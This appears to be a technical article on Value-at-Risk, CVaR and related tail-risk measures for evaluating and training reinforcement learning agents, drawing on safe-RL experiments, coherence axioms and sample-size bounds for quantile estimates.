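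The median-maximising agent has the highest mean in the table and the lowest 1% VaR. Its curve crosses the Gaussian agent's between the 10% and 30% levels. In a second version of the task, where the penalties have infinite variance, the agent with the highest mean again has the lowest 1% VaR, −74.51.

Of the two agents trained to maximise the 10% quantile, the one using the Gaussian assumption stayed clear of the cliff. The one using the Laplace assumption had a 10% VaR of 5.00, no better than the 6.20 of the agent trained without regard to the tail. A risk-averse training objective therefore does not guarantee a good tail, which can only be checked by measuring the finished policy.

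The agent that maximised its worst case has a nearly flat curve at zero and almost never collects the goal reward. The Gaussian agent is above it at all four levels. If this held at every level, the Gaussian agent's return would have first-order stochastic dominance over the other's. Policy X dominates policy Y in this sense if

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G_X) \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G_Y) \quad \text{for every } \alpha,$$

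with a strict inequality over some range of levels. An equivalent condition is that for every score $x$,

$$P(G_X \le x) \le P(G_Y \le x)$$

so whatever score counts as a bad result, X is no more likely than Y to end at or below it. The dominating policy also has a higher mean and at least as high a CVaR at every level, so no choice of α can reverse the verdict.

Suppose an engineer improves policy A so that it fails in 2% of episodes instead of 4%. The new curve is −90 up to α = 0.02 and 10 above that, so the new policy dominates the old one. It does not dominate policy B, because B is still far better at α = 0.01. Dominance only compares the returns of two policies, so it does not make the improved policy safe, which still loses 90 points in one of every 50 episodes.

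### Costs that are acceptable only on average

Tetteh and Fleming's experiments provide the most direct evidence that averages can hide unsafe episodes. They measure the CVaR of the episode cost at α = 0.10, not the VaR of the return, and call a policy tail-safe if that CVaR is within the budget of 25.

The experiments began with five standard algorithms that try to keep the mean cost within a budget. In PointGoal1, a simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards placed around the arena, and the cost goes up at every step where it violates a safety rule.

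| Algorithm | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR of cost, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO's mean cost of 19 is within the budget, but its worst 10% of episodes average 139. Those episodes account for about 73% of its total cost, and the remaining 90% of episodes average less than 6.

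Across PointGoal1 and two harder navigation tasks, the tail cost ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The highest figure comes from a single training run, and the next highest, 14.1, from two. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost also exceeded the budget, so the mean alone was enough to reject the policy, and the tail only showed how bad its worst episodes were. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, which had a mean cost within the budget.

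The mean hid more in a later experiment on PointPush1 with OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work. It penalises the predicted tail of the cost during training. The mean cost was 20 and the CVaR was 204. For costs that are never negative, CVaR at α = 0.10 can be at most ten times the mean, so this result is at the limit and nearly all the cost fell in the worst tenth of the episodes. Allowing for rounding, the other ninety episodes had a combined cost below 15 on average across the three seeds, so the average VaR at α = 0.10 must also have been below 15. The method would have looked safe by VaR at this level, although its CVaR was eight times the budget.

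A robot that enters a hazard area and stays there adds to its cost at every step, so a cost of 204 does not mean 204 separate accidents. Tetteh and Fleming traced how costs built up in 40 episodes per task, and in the worst navigation episodes the violations continued over long stretches of the run. OQ-SAC's mean return on PointPush1 was also −0.1, so the policy was taking risks without achieving anything.

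### Rare and severe against frequent and mild

Tetteh and Fleming compared different numbers of hazards in PointGoal1, using one policy for each setting. With two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within the budget, but the CVaR, the mean cost of the ten worst episodes, was 116.2. Those ten episodes therefore had a total cost of 1,162. Four of them were within the budget and contributed at most 100 in total, so the six unsafe episodes averaged at least 177, about seven times the budget.

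With one hazard, only 90% of the episodes were within budget, but the CVaR was 40.9. That policy went over budget more often than the two-hazard policy, but by much less, and the two cost curves cross. At α = 0.07, the VaR of the cost is within budget only for the two-hazard policy, but the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes is lower for the one-hazard policy. An evaluator who counted only the share of safe episodes would have preferred the two-hazard policy, despite its far more severe failures.

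The same experiment shows why it matters that these are costs rather than returns. Tetteh and Fleming give the mean return of all episodes and of the safe ones, so the mean return of the unsafe ones can be calculated.

| Hazards | Episodes within budget | Mean return, safe episodes | Mean return, unsafe episodes | CVaR of cost, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 27.4 | 27.1 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 34% | 27.7 | 26.3 | 176.9 |
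| 16 | 63% | 4.9 | 10.0 | 397.2 |

With four or eight hazards, safe and unsafe episodes earned almost the same return on average. With sixteen, the unsafe episodes earned about twice as much as the safe ones. A quantile curve of these returns would do little to reveal the unsafe episodes, and with sixteen hazards many of them would probably be towards the high-return end.

### When training can improve the tail

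Stricter training does not always improve a bad tail. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of tightening the constraint, including a critic that predicts the tail of the cost and a penalty that replaces the reward once the robot has used up its cost budget. None of the 17 policies they evaluated, including an unconstrained reference, was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130.

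Simulated walking and running robots, whose cost counts the steps spent above a speed limit, were easier to control. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean return of 3,255, a mean cost of 308 and a CVaR of 597. OQ-SAC had a lower return, 2,868, but a CVaR of 0. It was also tail-safe on every seed for two of the other three robots.

This success did not require penalising the tail. On Hopper, a variant of OQ-SAC that penalised the average predicted cost had a CVaR of 0.5 and a higher return than the full method. SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper when Tetteh and Fleming gave it a mean-cost target well below 25, although they tested this with only one seed.

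The results suggest that training can control the tail if episodes that are both safe and productive are common. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in all 200 episodes on HalfCheetah, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were safe, though some of those also had a high return. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't isolate it. At least one method succeeded on every walking or running task, and none succeeded on any navigation task, so any other difference between the two groups could be the cause.

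Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge this problem and several others. Each tail estimate is an average of only ten episodes, most results use three training seeds, and the comparison of hazard counts uses one seed. They did not test agents that see through a camera or tasks with several kinds of cost. Their figures are good evidence that the tail can be large even when the mean is acceptable, but weaker evidence about which algorithm has the smallest tail.

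Fukazawa and colleagues found a clearer benefit from training on the tail, at least at first. They used a simulated two-legged robot that risks a penalty of 30 points whenever it leans too far. A policy that only imitated the recorded data had a mean return of 617 and a CVaR of −96 at α = 0.10. Adding a CVaR term to the training objective lowered the mean slightly, to 586, and raised the CVaR to 128. The means differ by about 5%, so reporting only the means would have left out almost the whole effect.

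The benefit disappeared in a further test on the same task, in which Fukazawa and colleagues let episodes run for up to 1,000 steps and used a fixed training checkpoint instead of selecting one. The method with the CVaR term had a mean of 384 and a CVaR of −310, with large differences between seeds. Either change could have contributed, because longer episodes give the robot more chances to incur penalties, and selecting a checkpoint can make a method look better than it is.

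### A driving agent that chose by a low quantile

Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, tested whether choosing actions by the lower tail of their predicted returns reduces accidents. They trained one agent in CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator, with a critic that predicts quantiles of the future return. The agent then drove 1,000 episodes choosing the action with the highest predicted mean and another 1,000 choosing the action with the highest predicted 10% quantile. They measured the accidents, but the quantiles are the critic's predictions for single actions rather than VaRs of measured episode returns.

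| Result | Choosing by the mean | Choosing by the 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Kilometres per opposite-lane infraction | 1.35 | 4.55 |
| Kilometres per collision with a static object | 3.54 | No collisions |
| Kilometres per collision with a pedestrian | 16.41 | 52.33 |
| Kilometres per collision with a car | 1.53 | 0.70 |
| Average impact of a collision with a car | 1,079 | 497 |

Most measures improved. Collisions with cars became more than twice as frequent, but their average impact fell by about half. Mavrin and colleagues present these results as a significant improvement in safety with one exception.

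The exception is large when converted into counts. The agent drove about 99 kilometres with the mean rule, which works out to roughly 64 collisions with cars, and 105 kilometres with the cautious quantile rule, which works out to roughly 150. Collisions with pedestrians fell from about six to two. Total infractions were about 171 with the mean rule and 175 with the quantile rule, so the quantile rule changed the kind of infraction much more than the number.

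Whether that counts as safer driving depends on how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than a car. The training reward did not reflect this difference, since it subtracted one point for hitting a pedestrian, the same as for driving in the wrong lane.

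## Value-at-Risk compared with other measures of the tail

Policy A, which returns +10 in 96% of its episodes and −90 in the other 4%, has a VaR of +10 at α = 0.05. Its CVaR at the same level is −70, because the worst 5% of its episodes are the 4% that fail and another 1% that succeed:

$$\frac{0.04 \times (-90) + 0.01 \times 10}{0.05} = -70$$

If the designer scored each failure at −9,000 instead of −90, the CVaR would fall to −7,198 and the VaR would stay at +10. The table compares A with this variant and three other policies. Any return below zero counts as a hazard.

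| Policy | VaR, 5% | CVaR, 5% | Hazard probability | Lowest return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails in 4% of episodes, for −90 | 10 | −70 | 0.04 | −90 | 19.6 |
| Fails in 4%, for −9,000 | 10 | −7,198 | 0.04 | −9,000 | 1,766 |
| Fails in 1%, for −390 | 10 | −70 | 0.01 | −390 | 39.8 |
| Fails in 6%, for −90 | −90 | −90 | 0.06 | −90 | 23.7 |
| Never fails: +2 in 96%, +102 in 4% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 19.6 |

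VaR depends on how often returns fall below a threshold, but not on how far below they fall. CVaR combines both into one number. Policy A fails in 4% of episodes but has the same CVaR as the policy that fails in 1%, so an evaluator can't tell from CVaR alone whether to expect frequent accidents or rare, severe ones.

The hazard probability doesn't depend on the score, so a badly chosen penalty can't distort it. But someone has to define the hazard first, and every accident that meets the definition counts the same. A and the policy that never fails still have the same standard deviation.

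An evaluator sees only the worst return among the episodes that were run, not the lowest possible return. Ten episodes of A have a 34% chance of including a failure, and a hundred have a 98% chance. Extra episodes can lower the worst observed return but never raise it, so it is a poor way to compare agents that ran for different numbers of episodes.

For costs, VaR has a direct link to a probability. If $d$ is the highest acceptable episode cost, then

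$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le d \iff P(C > d) \le \alpha$$

because both sides mean that at least a fraction 1 − α of episodes cost $d$ or less. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the probability on the right the outage probability. They argue that an insurer needs CVaR to set a premium, while a developer of self-driving cars needs the quantile to guarantee a probability of accidents.

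A VaR limit bounds the probability of an accident if exceeding the cost threshold $d$ is itself the accident. For example, if an episode costs 1 when there is a crash and 0 otherwise, and $d = 0$, then the outage probability (the probability that the cost exceeds $d$) is the probability of a crash. But if the cost counts the steps a car spends too close to pedestrians and $d = 25$, the car can hit someone in an episode that costs 3, so the VaR limit doesn't bound the probability of a crash.

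### The case against Value-at-Risk

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an extreme example of what VaR leaves out. A robot can choose between two controllers. The cautious one has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The reckless one has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, the VaR of the cost is 2 for the cautious controller and 1.99 for the reckless one. A robot that minimised VaR would accept a 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion to lower its VaR by 0.01. If it minimised CVaR instead, it would choose the cautious controller.

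VaR can also mislead when risks add up. Suppose policy A runs twice, independently, and the evaluator adds the two returns.

| Outcome | Total return $x$ | Probability | $F(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs fail | −180 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| One run fails | −80 | 0.0768 | 0.0784 |
| Neither run fails | 20 | 0.9216 | 1.0000 |

Each run has a 5% VaR of +10, and the two values sum to +20. But the 5% VaR of the total return is −80, because 7.84% of pairs include a failure. A robot could therefore pass a 5% test on each half of a mission and fail the same test on the whole.

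Adding the two separate CVaRs errs on the safe side here, because their sum is −140 and the CVaR of the total is only −83.2. CVaR is subadditive, which means that the risk of two things together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. VaR violates this property at some levels but not at others. The property holds at α = 0.04, where each run has a VaR of −90, the sum is −180, and the VaR of the total is −80.

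### Do the axioms suit an agent's score?

Subadditivity is one of four axioms that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed for measures of financial risk in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). A measure that satisfies all four is called coherent. Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms and argue that any measure of a robot's risk should satisfy all six. To motivate the axioms, they imagine a Robot Certification Agency that measures a robot's risk by the amount of money its owner must deposit to cover the costs it might cause.

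| Axiom | Requirement | Does VaR satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another in every situation needs at least as large a deposit | Yes |
| Translation invariance | A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount | Yes |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit | Yes |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits | No |
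| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum | Yes |
| Law invariance | Robots with the same cost distribution need the same deposit | Yes |

CVaR, the mean and the worst case satisfy all six. The mean plus the variance, which roboticists often use, satisfies only law invariance, and Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which it favors the worse of two controllers. The first has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the second has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The second never has a lower cost, but its costs are less spread out, so it scores 3.44 against 3.75, and a robot minimizing the score would choose it.

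Monotonicity clearly suits an agent's score. So do translation invariance and positive homogeneity, since they only say that moving the zero point or changing the unit shouldn't alter the verdict. (A bonus of one point per step doesn't count as moving the zero point, because episodes differ in length.)

Law invariance is a reasonable axiom only while the test conditions match the conditions of use, though Majumdar and Pavone think it should apply to any robot. Suppose one robot fails at random in 4% of episodes, and another fails every time it meets a certain layout, which occurs in 4% of the test episodes. They have the same quantile curve and, by this axiom, the same risk. In a building where that layout is common, the second robot would fail far more often.

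Subadditivity applies only where it makes sense to add two costs, and comonotone additivity has the same limit. It makes sense to add costs across a fleet of delivery robots, or across the runs of a single mission. Majumdar and Pavone are themselves unsure whether subadditivity suits low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot with one penalty for leaning its torso and another for looking away from a target. The robot can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what separate deposits for them would mean. For a single robot judged on single episodes, subadditivity is of little relevance, and the stronger objection to VaR is that it leaves out the severity of failures.

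The whole argument also assumes that costs are measured in money rather than points. With points, the designer of policy A may have chosen −90 because it made training work, and the CVaR of −70 would then reflect that choice as much as any harm.

### The case for Value-at-Risk

If two teams scored the same accident at −90 and −9,000, their CVaRs would differ by a factor of about 100, but their 5% VaRs would be the same. This insensitivity is an advantage when nobody knows how large the penalty for an accident should be. VaR is also easy to understand without statistics, because it is the score the agent reaches in all but the worst 5% of episodes. Its confidence limits can be calculated without assuming anything about the shape of the return distribution.

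VaR exists even when extreme penalties are common enough that the mean does not. This matters less for trained agents than for markets, because a time limit and bounded rewards guarantee a finite mean.

A subtler advantage is that VaR is elicitable, meaning that a scoring rule can rank forecasts of it. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, trace the idea to work by Gneiting in 2011 and use the standard rule for quantiles. If the forecast is $y$ and the episode returns $x$, the penalty is

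$$S(y, x) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(x - y) & \text{if } x \ge y \\ (1-\alpha)\,(y - x) & \text{if } x < y \end{cases}$$

For policy A at α = 0.05, a forecast of +10 has an average penalty of 0.04 × 0.95 × 100 = 3.8, and a forecast of −90 has an average penalty of 0.96 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.8. The correct VaR, +10, has the lower penalty, so an evaluator could compare two critics' average penalties on fresh episodes to decide which predicts the tail better.

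CVaR has no such scoring rule, as policy A shows. Suppose one did exist. On a dry floor, the robot behaves like policy A and has a 5% CVaR of −70, so a forecast of −70 would have the lowest average penalty. On a wet floor, its return is always −70, so the same forecast would have the lowest average penalty there too. If half the episodes take place on each floor, a forecast's average penalty is the mean of its penalties on the two floors, so −70 would still have the lowest. But the CVaR over both floors is −78, because the worst 5% of episodes are 2% at −90 and 3% at −70. The wrong forecast would have the lowest average penalty, so the rule can't exist. Scoring rules do exist for VaR and CVaR stated together.

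In this example, a robot that must have a CVaR of at least −70 passes on each floor but fails on the two combined. This can't happen with VaR, because a robot that falls below some score in fewer than 5% of episodes on each floor also does so in fewer than 5% overall. Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar case in which a plan has an acceptable CVaR in every state the robot could reach after one step, but not at the start. To avoid this, they apply the risk measure afresh at every step, though they admit that the result is hard to interpret.

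Elicitability can fail when accidents are rare. Hau and colleagues note that it fails when the quantile is not unique, as at the edge of a jump in the curve. For example, at α = 0.04, every forecast for policy A between −90 and +10 has the same average penalty, 3.84.

VaR is also unstable near such a point. If A's failure rate rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, perhaps because the floor is slightly more slippery, its 5% VaR drops from +10 to −90, while its CVaR moves only from −88 to −90. VaR can therefore be very sensitive to the number of failures, although it is robust to their size. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) smooths these jumps by averaging the quantiles over a short interval just below the chosen level. For policy A, averaging from α = 0.03 to 0.05 gives −40, which changes gradually with the failure rate.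 Extending the interval down to zero turns the average into CVaR.

### The change in the bank rules

In the 1990s, the Basel Committee let banks use their own VaR models for market risk. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Committee revised its guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR. They cite the change as a sign of how influential the coherence axioms had become. The Committee's stated reason was that VaR fails to capture tail risk, meaning the size of the losses beyond the threshold.

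According to Hau and colleagues, the Committee kept VaR in its rules for credit valuation adjustment, which corrects the price of a derivative for the chance that the other party defaults. It did so because VaR is easier to backtest, which means comparing past forecasts with what then happened. To backtest a 5% VaR, a bank can count the days when losses exceeded the VaR and check whether they make up about 5% of all days. Backtesting CVaR requires checking the average size of those rare losses, and a few days can dominate that average.

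An evaluator with a simulator can estimate CVaR more easily than a bank can, because the evaluator can run more episodes to collect more failures to average. The case for CVaR is therefore stronger in simulation, provided the scores measure harm.

### What the whole curve recovers

Much of the case against VaR is really a case against reporting it at one level. Since CVaR is an average of VaRs, anyone with the quantile curve can compute it. The calculation also runs backwards:

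$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{d}{d\alpha}\bigl[\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\bigr]$$

wherever the curve has no jump, so a complete CVaR curve and a complete VaR curve contain the same information. Majumdar and Pavone cite a more general theorem, by which every measure that satisfies the six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. A reader can compute any of these from a published quantile curve.

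The curve also shows how severe failures are. In the example with the 10-billion cost, the reckless controller's curve shows the disaster at every level below 20%.

Plotting VaR across quantiles only partly answers the objection. A curve estimated from a finite number of episodes gives little information about failures too rare to appear in the sample. And if a safety standard sets a limit only at α = 0.05, compliance still depends on a single VaR, even when the full curve is available.

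The curve doesn't solve the problem of adding risks either. Two runs of policy A have the same individual curves whether they always fail together or never do. Their total return has a 5% VaR of +20 and a CVaR of −140 if they always fail together, but both figures are −80 if they never do. To measure a fleet's risk, an evaluator has to record the fleet's total return in each trial.

### Value-at-Risk as a training target

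VaR ignores the severity of tail outcomes, which does more damage when an agent trains against it. Suppose the training objective is the highest mean return with at most 5% of episodes above a cost of 25. An episode with a cost of 26 counts the same against the limit as one with a cost of 2,600. The agent can satisfy the limit by keeping 95% of its episodes at or below 25 and taking any risk that raises the mean return in the rest. Basak and Shapiro described the financial version of this problem in 2001, finding that investors under a VaR limit often hold more risky assets than investors without one, and so lose more when losses occur.

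An agent can exploit this most fully if it knows how the episode is going. Hau and colleagues point out that the best policy for VaR may have to depend on the episode's history as well as the current state. In the method Luo and Delage describe, the agent tracks the reward collected so far and uses it to decide how cautious to be. Under a pure VaR objective, an agent that has already exceeded its cost limit has no incentive to avoid further costs.

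#### Constraining a quantile directly

Jung and colleagues' Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO) maximises the expected return while keeping a quantile of the total cost at or below a limit $d$. Standard training methods can't do this directly because they break an expected total into contributions from individual steps, and a quantile isn't an expected total. Jung and colleagues prove that the quantile is close to an expected total if an extra cost is added to each step, under assumptions that include a smooth cost distribution and deterministic transitions. The extra cost is higher for steps that are more likely to lead to a total cost exactly at the quantile.

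Training then repeats these steps:

1. A critic learns several quantiles of the future cost from each state.
2. The algorithm fits a Weibull curve, a flexible formula for how quickly a tail thins out, to the highest of those quantiles.
3. It uses the fitted tail to compute the extra cost of each step.
4. It updates the policy to raise the return minus λ times the adjusted cost.
5. It adjusts λ to bring the outage probability to its target.

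Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten training seeds each. An episode's cost rose by 1 on every step in which the robot touched a hazard or another wrong object, and the limit was 15. A standard method that constrains the mean cost kept the mean near 15, but about 35% of its episodes exceeded the limit. QCPO was given targets of 10% and 20% for the share of episodes over the limit, and it stayed close to them on all three tasks. It earned a lower return than the mean-constrained method, as expected with a stricter constraint.

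They also compared it with WCSAC, a method that constrains CVaR, which should be stricter than constraining VaR. WCSAC nonetheless missed its targets on the two harder tasks. A version with the Weibull tail met the target, so the failure came from WCSAC's assumption that costs follow a normal distribution. The comparison therefore shows that modeling the tail well matters, but it provides little evidence about whether VaR or CVaR is the better constraint.

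The main results are returns and outage probabilities. Neither measures whether the episodes above the limit became worse, which is the danger Basak and Shapiro identified.

#### Using the mean and variance instead

Tangri and Calliess (2026) present Canary, a method for much stricter limits, in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. If only 2% of episodes may go over the limit, a batch of 100 contains about two that do, and an estimate based on those two is very noisy. CVaR training has a similar weakness. Luo and Delage explain that the usual method updates the policy with only the worst fraction α of sampled episodes, so the agent learns nothing from its successes.

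Canary avoids estimating the tail. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, provided the limit ℓ is above the mean:

$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}$$

The right-hand side falls to 0.02 only if the mean is at least seven standard deviations below the limit, whereas a normal distribution would need only about two. But the bound can be exact when accidents are rare and severe. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in 98% of episodes and 100 in the other 2% has a mean cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 14, which puts 100 exactly seven standard deviations above the mean.

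Unlike VaR alone, the Cantelli constraint also accounts for the severity of overshoots, because larger ones raise σ and make the constraint harder to satisfy. Any policy that satisfies it also keeps its CVaR within the limit.

Tangri and Calliess trained 30 seeds on each of three tasks, with a target of 2%. EcoAnt involves a four-legged robot with a battery budget, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles to avoid. The table shows averages over the second half of training for Canary, PPO (which is unconstrained) and CVaR-CPO (which constrains CVaR).

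| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Seeds within the 2% target | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
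| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary had the fewest episodes over the limit on every task, but its returns on EcoAnt and PointGoal were only about 6% of PPO's. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the target on as many seeds as Canary and had higher returns. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that their constraint can reject policies that would satisfy the VaR limit and earn higher returns.

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, no seed satisfied the Cantelli constraint. It requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, but the mean was typically about six below on EcoAnt and five on PointGoal. The policies that met the 2% target there did so without the constraint's guarantee, which also covers CVaR.

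The same experiments show that assuming a normal distribution can greatly underestimate the risk of exceeding the limit. A normal distribution with EcoAnt's mean and standard deviation would put that risk at around one in a billion, but the measured rate was about two million times higher.

### Value-at-Risk in chains of agents

Some tasks need several agents in sequence. In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) give the example of a drone that flies from one room to another through either of two intermediate rooms, with a separately trained agent for each leg. They base the loss on how close the drone comes to an obstacle and look for the route with the lowest VaR. The loss for a route is the largest loss on any leg rather than the sum, because a wide margin on one leg does not make a near miss on another any safer.

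With the largest loss, VaRs combine in a simple way. The evaluator divides the tail level α among the agents, so that the shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ add up to α. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\bigl(\max(L_1, \dots, L_m)\bigr) \le \max_i \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_i}(L_i)$$

This works because the chance that at least one agent exceeds the bound is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For example, two runs of policy A each return less than +10 in under 5% of episodes. With α = 0.10 split equally between them, both should return +10 or more in at least 90% of pairs, and the true figure is 92.16%. The earlier mistake was to give each run the full 5% instead of splitting it between them.

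Dividing α equally among the legs is rarely best, since a dangerous leg needs a larger share than an easy one. Shabadi and Alur's algorithm cuts α into small units and works through the possible routes from the start, keeping the best route and division found so far for each intermediate point and each amount of α used. This avoids testing every route separately, which matters because the number of routes can grow exponentially. In a maze of 16 rooms with eight agents per route and α = 0.10, the algorithm gave one agent 23% of α and another none.

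On simulated navigation, manipulation and box-carrying tasks, the method found the same best route as an exhaustive search, and its VaR estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the intended quantile. In a test with artificial losses, the estimates remained reasonable for correlations between losses of up to 0.5 but failed when the losses were perfectly correlated.

The upper bound holds whether or not the losses are independent, but the proof that it is close to the true VaR requires independence. Shabadi and Alur argue that independence is realistic when losses describe how an agent behaves rather than whether it succeeds. That seems doubtful for a drone, because each agent starts where the previous one stopped, and a bad approach to a doorway can make the next leg more dangerous. The bound becomes too cautious when losses are strongly correlated. If policy A failed in 4% of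 runs and two runs always failed together, a pair would include a failure only 4% of the time and pass a 5% test. But dividing the 5% equally would give each run a share of 2.5%, which is below its 4% failure rate, so the bound would predict a failure.

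## How many episodes a tail quantile needs

The worked examples so far began with known probabilities. With a real agent, an evaluator has only a sample of returns, and a second evaluation would produce a different sample. The number of episodes limits how far down the quantile curve the evaluator can reliably estimate returns.

### The worst of N episodes

The simplest guarantee uses only the lowest return. One episode returns more than the VaR at level α with probability at most 1 − α. If N episodes are independent, the probability that all of them return more is at most $(1-\alpha)^N$. Otherwise, at least one return is at or below the true VaR, and so is the lowest return. The lowest of N returns is therefore a lower confidence limit on the VaR, provided that

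$$(1-\alpha)^N \le \delta, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln (1-\alpha)}$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05. If many evaluators repeated the whole procedure, at least 95% of them would get a limit at or below the true VaR. This takes 59 episodes for α = 0.05, 299 for α = 0.01 and 2,995 for α = 0.001, or roughly 3/α.

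The formula works for a return distribution of any shape, but the limit it gives can be much too low. The stairwell robot's 5% VaR is 40, but its first 59 episodes have an 83% chance of including a fall, which would make the limit −60.

Copies of one episode, which a repeated seed can produce, are not independent, so a hundred of them count as one.

### What a clean record allows

The same calculation applies to hazards. If the hazard probability is $p$, the chance of seeing none in N episodes is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 with N = 100 gives $p$ = 0.0295, so a hundred episodes without a hazard are still consistent with a hazard probability of about 3%. For example, the stairwell robot falls in 3% of its episodes, but about one in 21 evaluations of 100 episodes would record no falls. For larger samples, a rule of thumb is that N episodes without a hazard are consistent with a hazard probability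 of up to 3/N.

If hazards do occur, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing that many hazards or fewer is 5%. One hazard in 100 episodes gives a limit of 4.7%, and three give 7.6%.

### Limits for one quantile and for the whole curve

When N is larger than the minimum, the lowest return is a needlessly cautious limit, and a higher position in the sorted list gives a better one. The number of returns at or below the true VaR follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability α, if returns vary continuously. For positions $l < u$ in the sorted list,

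$$P\bigl(G_{(l)} \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) \le G_{(u)}\bigr) \ge \sum_{k=l}^{u-1} \binom{N}{k} \alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

and this inequality also holds for returns with only a few distinct values. With 100 episodes and α = 0.05, the interval from the second-lowest to the eleventh-lowest return has at least 95% confidence. The estimate itself is the fifth-lowest.

For policy A, which loses 90 points in 4% of its episodes and earns 10 in the rest, this interval has a 91% chance of running from −90 to +10. A hundred episodes will therefore rarely be enough to tell whether A passes a 5% test. Because A's failure rate is so close to 5%, an evaluator would need roughly 1,300 episodes for a 50% chance of showing that it passes.

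The width of the interval in points depends on how thinly the returns are spread. For continuous returns and large samples, the standard error of an estimated quantile is

$$\frac{1}{f(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)} \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N}}$$

where $f$ is the density of returns at that quantile. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, point out that the square root shrinks towards the tail, but the low density there can more than cancel this. If returns follow a normal distribution, the 0.1% VaR has about 7.5 times the standard error of the median.

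An evaluator who wants to draw the whole quantile curve needs limits that hold at every level at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides them. If $\hat F(x)$ is the fraction of observed returns at or below $x$, then with confidence 1 − δ the true distribution function is within ε of it everywhere, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

At N = 100 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.136. Suppose the lowest of the hundred returns is 40. Just below 40, $\hat F$ is zero, but the band allows $F$ to be as high as 0.136. Up to 13.6% of episodes could have returns below 40, by any amount, so the band sets no useful lower limit on quantiles below about 14%.

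| α | Episodes for a limit at this level alone | Episodes before the band gives a limit at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 1.84 million |

The band is expensive because it has the same width in probability at every level. Near the median, an error of 0.01 in probability is small, but at α = 0.01 it is as large as the tail itself. The required number of episodes therefore grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α. (Chandak and colleagues' confidence limits do the same job for episodes logged under another policy.)

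### Why the bootstrap fails at the low end

Many researchers get error bars from the bootstrap. They draw N episodes with replacement from the N they have, repeat this thousands of times, and measure how much the estimate varies. This works well for the median of a few hundred returns but fails in the extreme lower tail, because no resample can contain a return lower than the lowest one observed.

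If 100 episodes contain no hazards, every bootstrap resample of them also contains none. The bootstrap interval for the hazard probability then runs from 0 to 0, although the correct upper limit is 3%.

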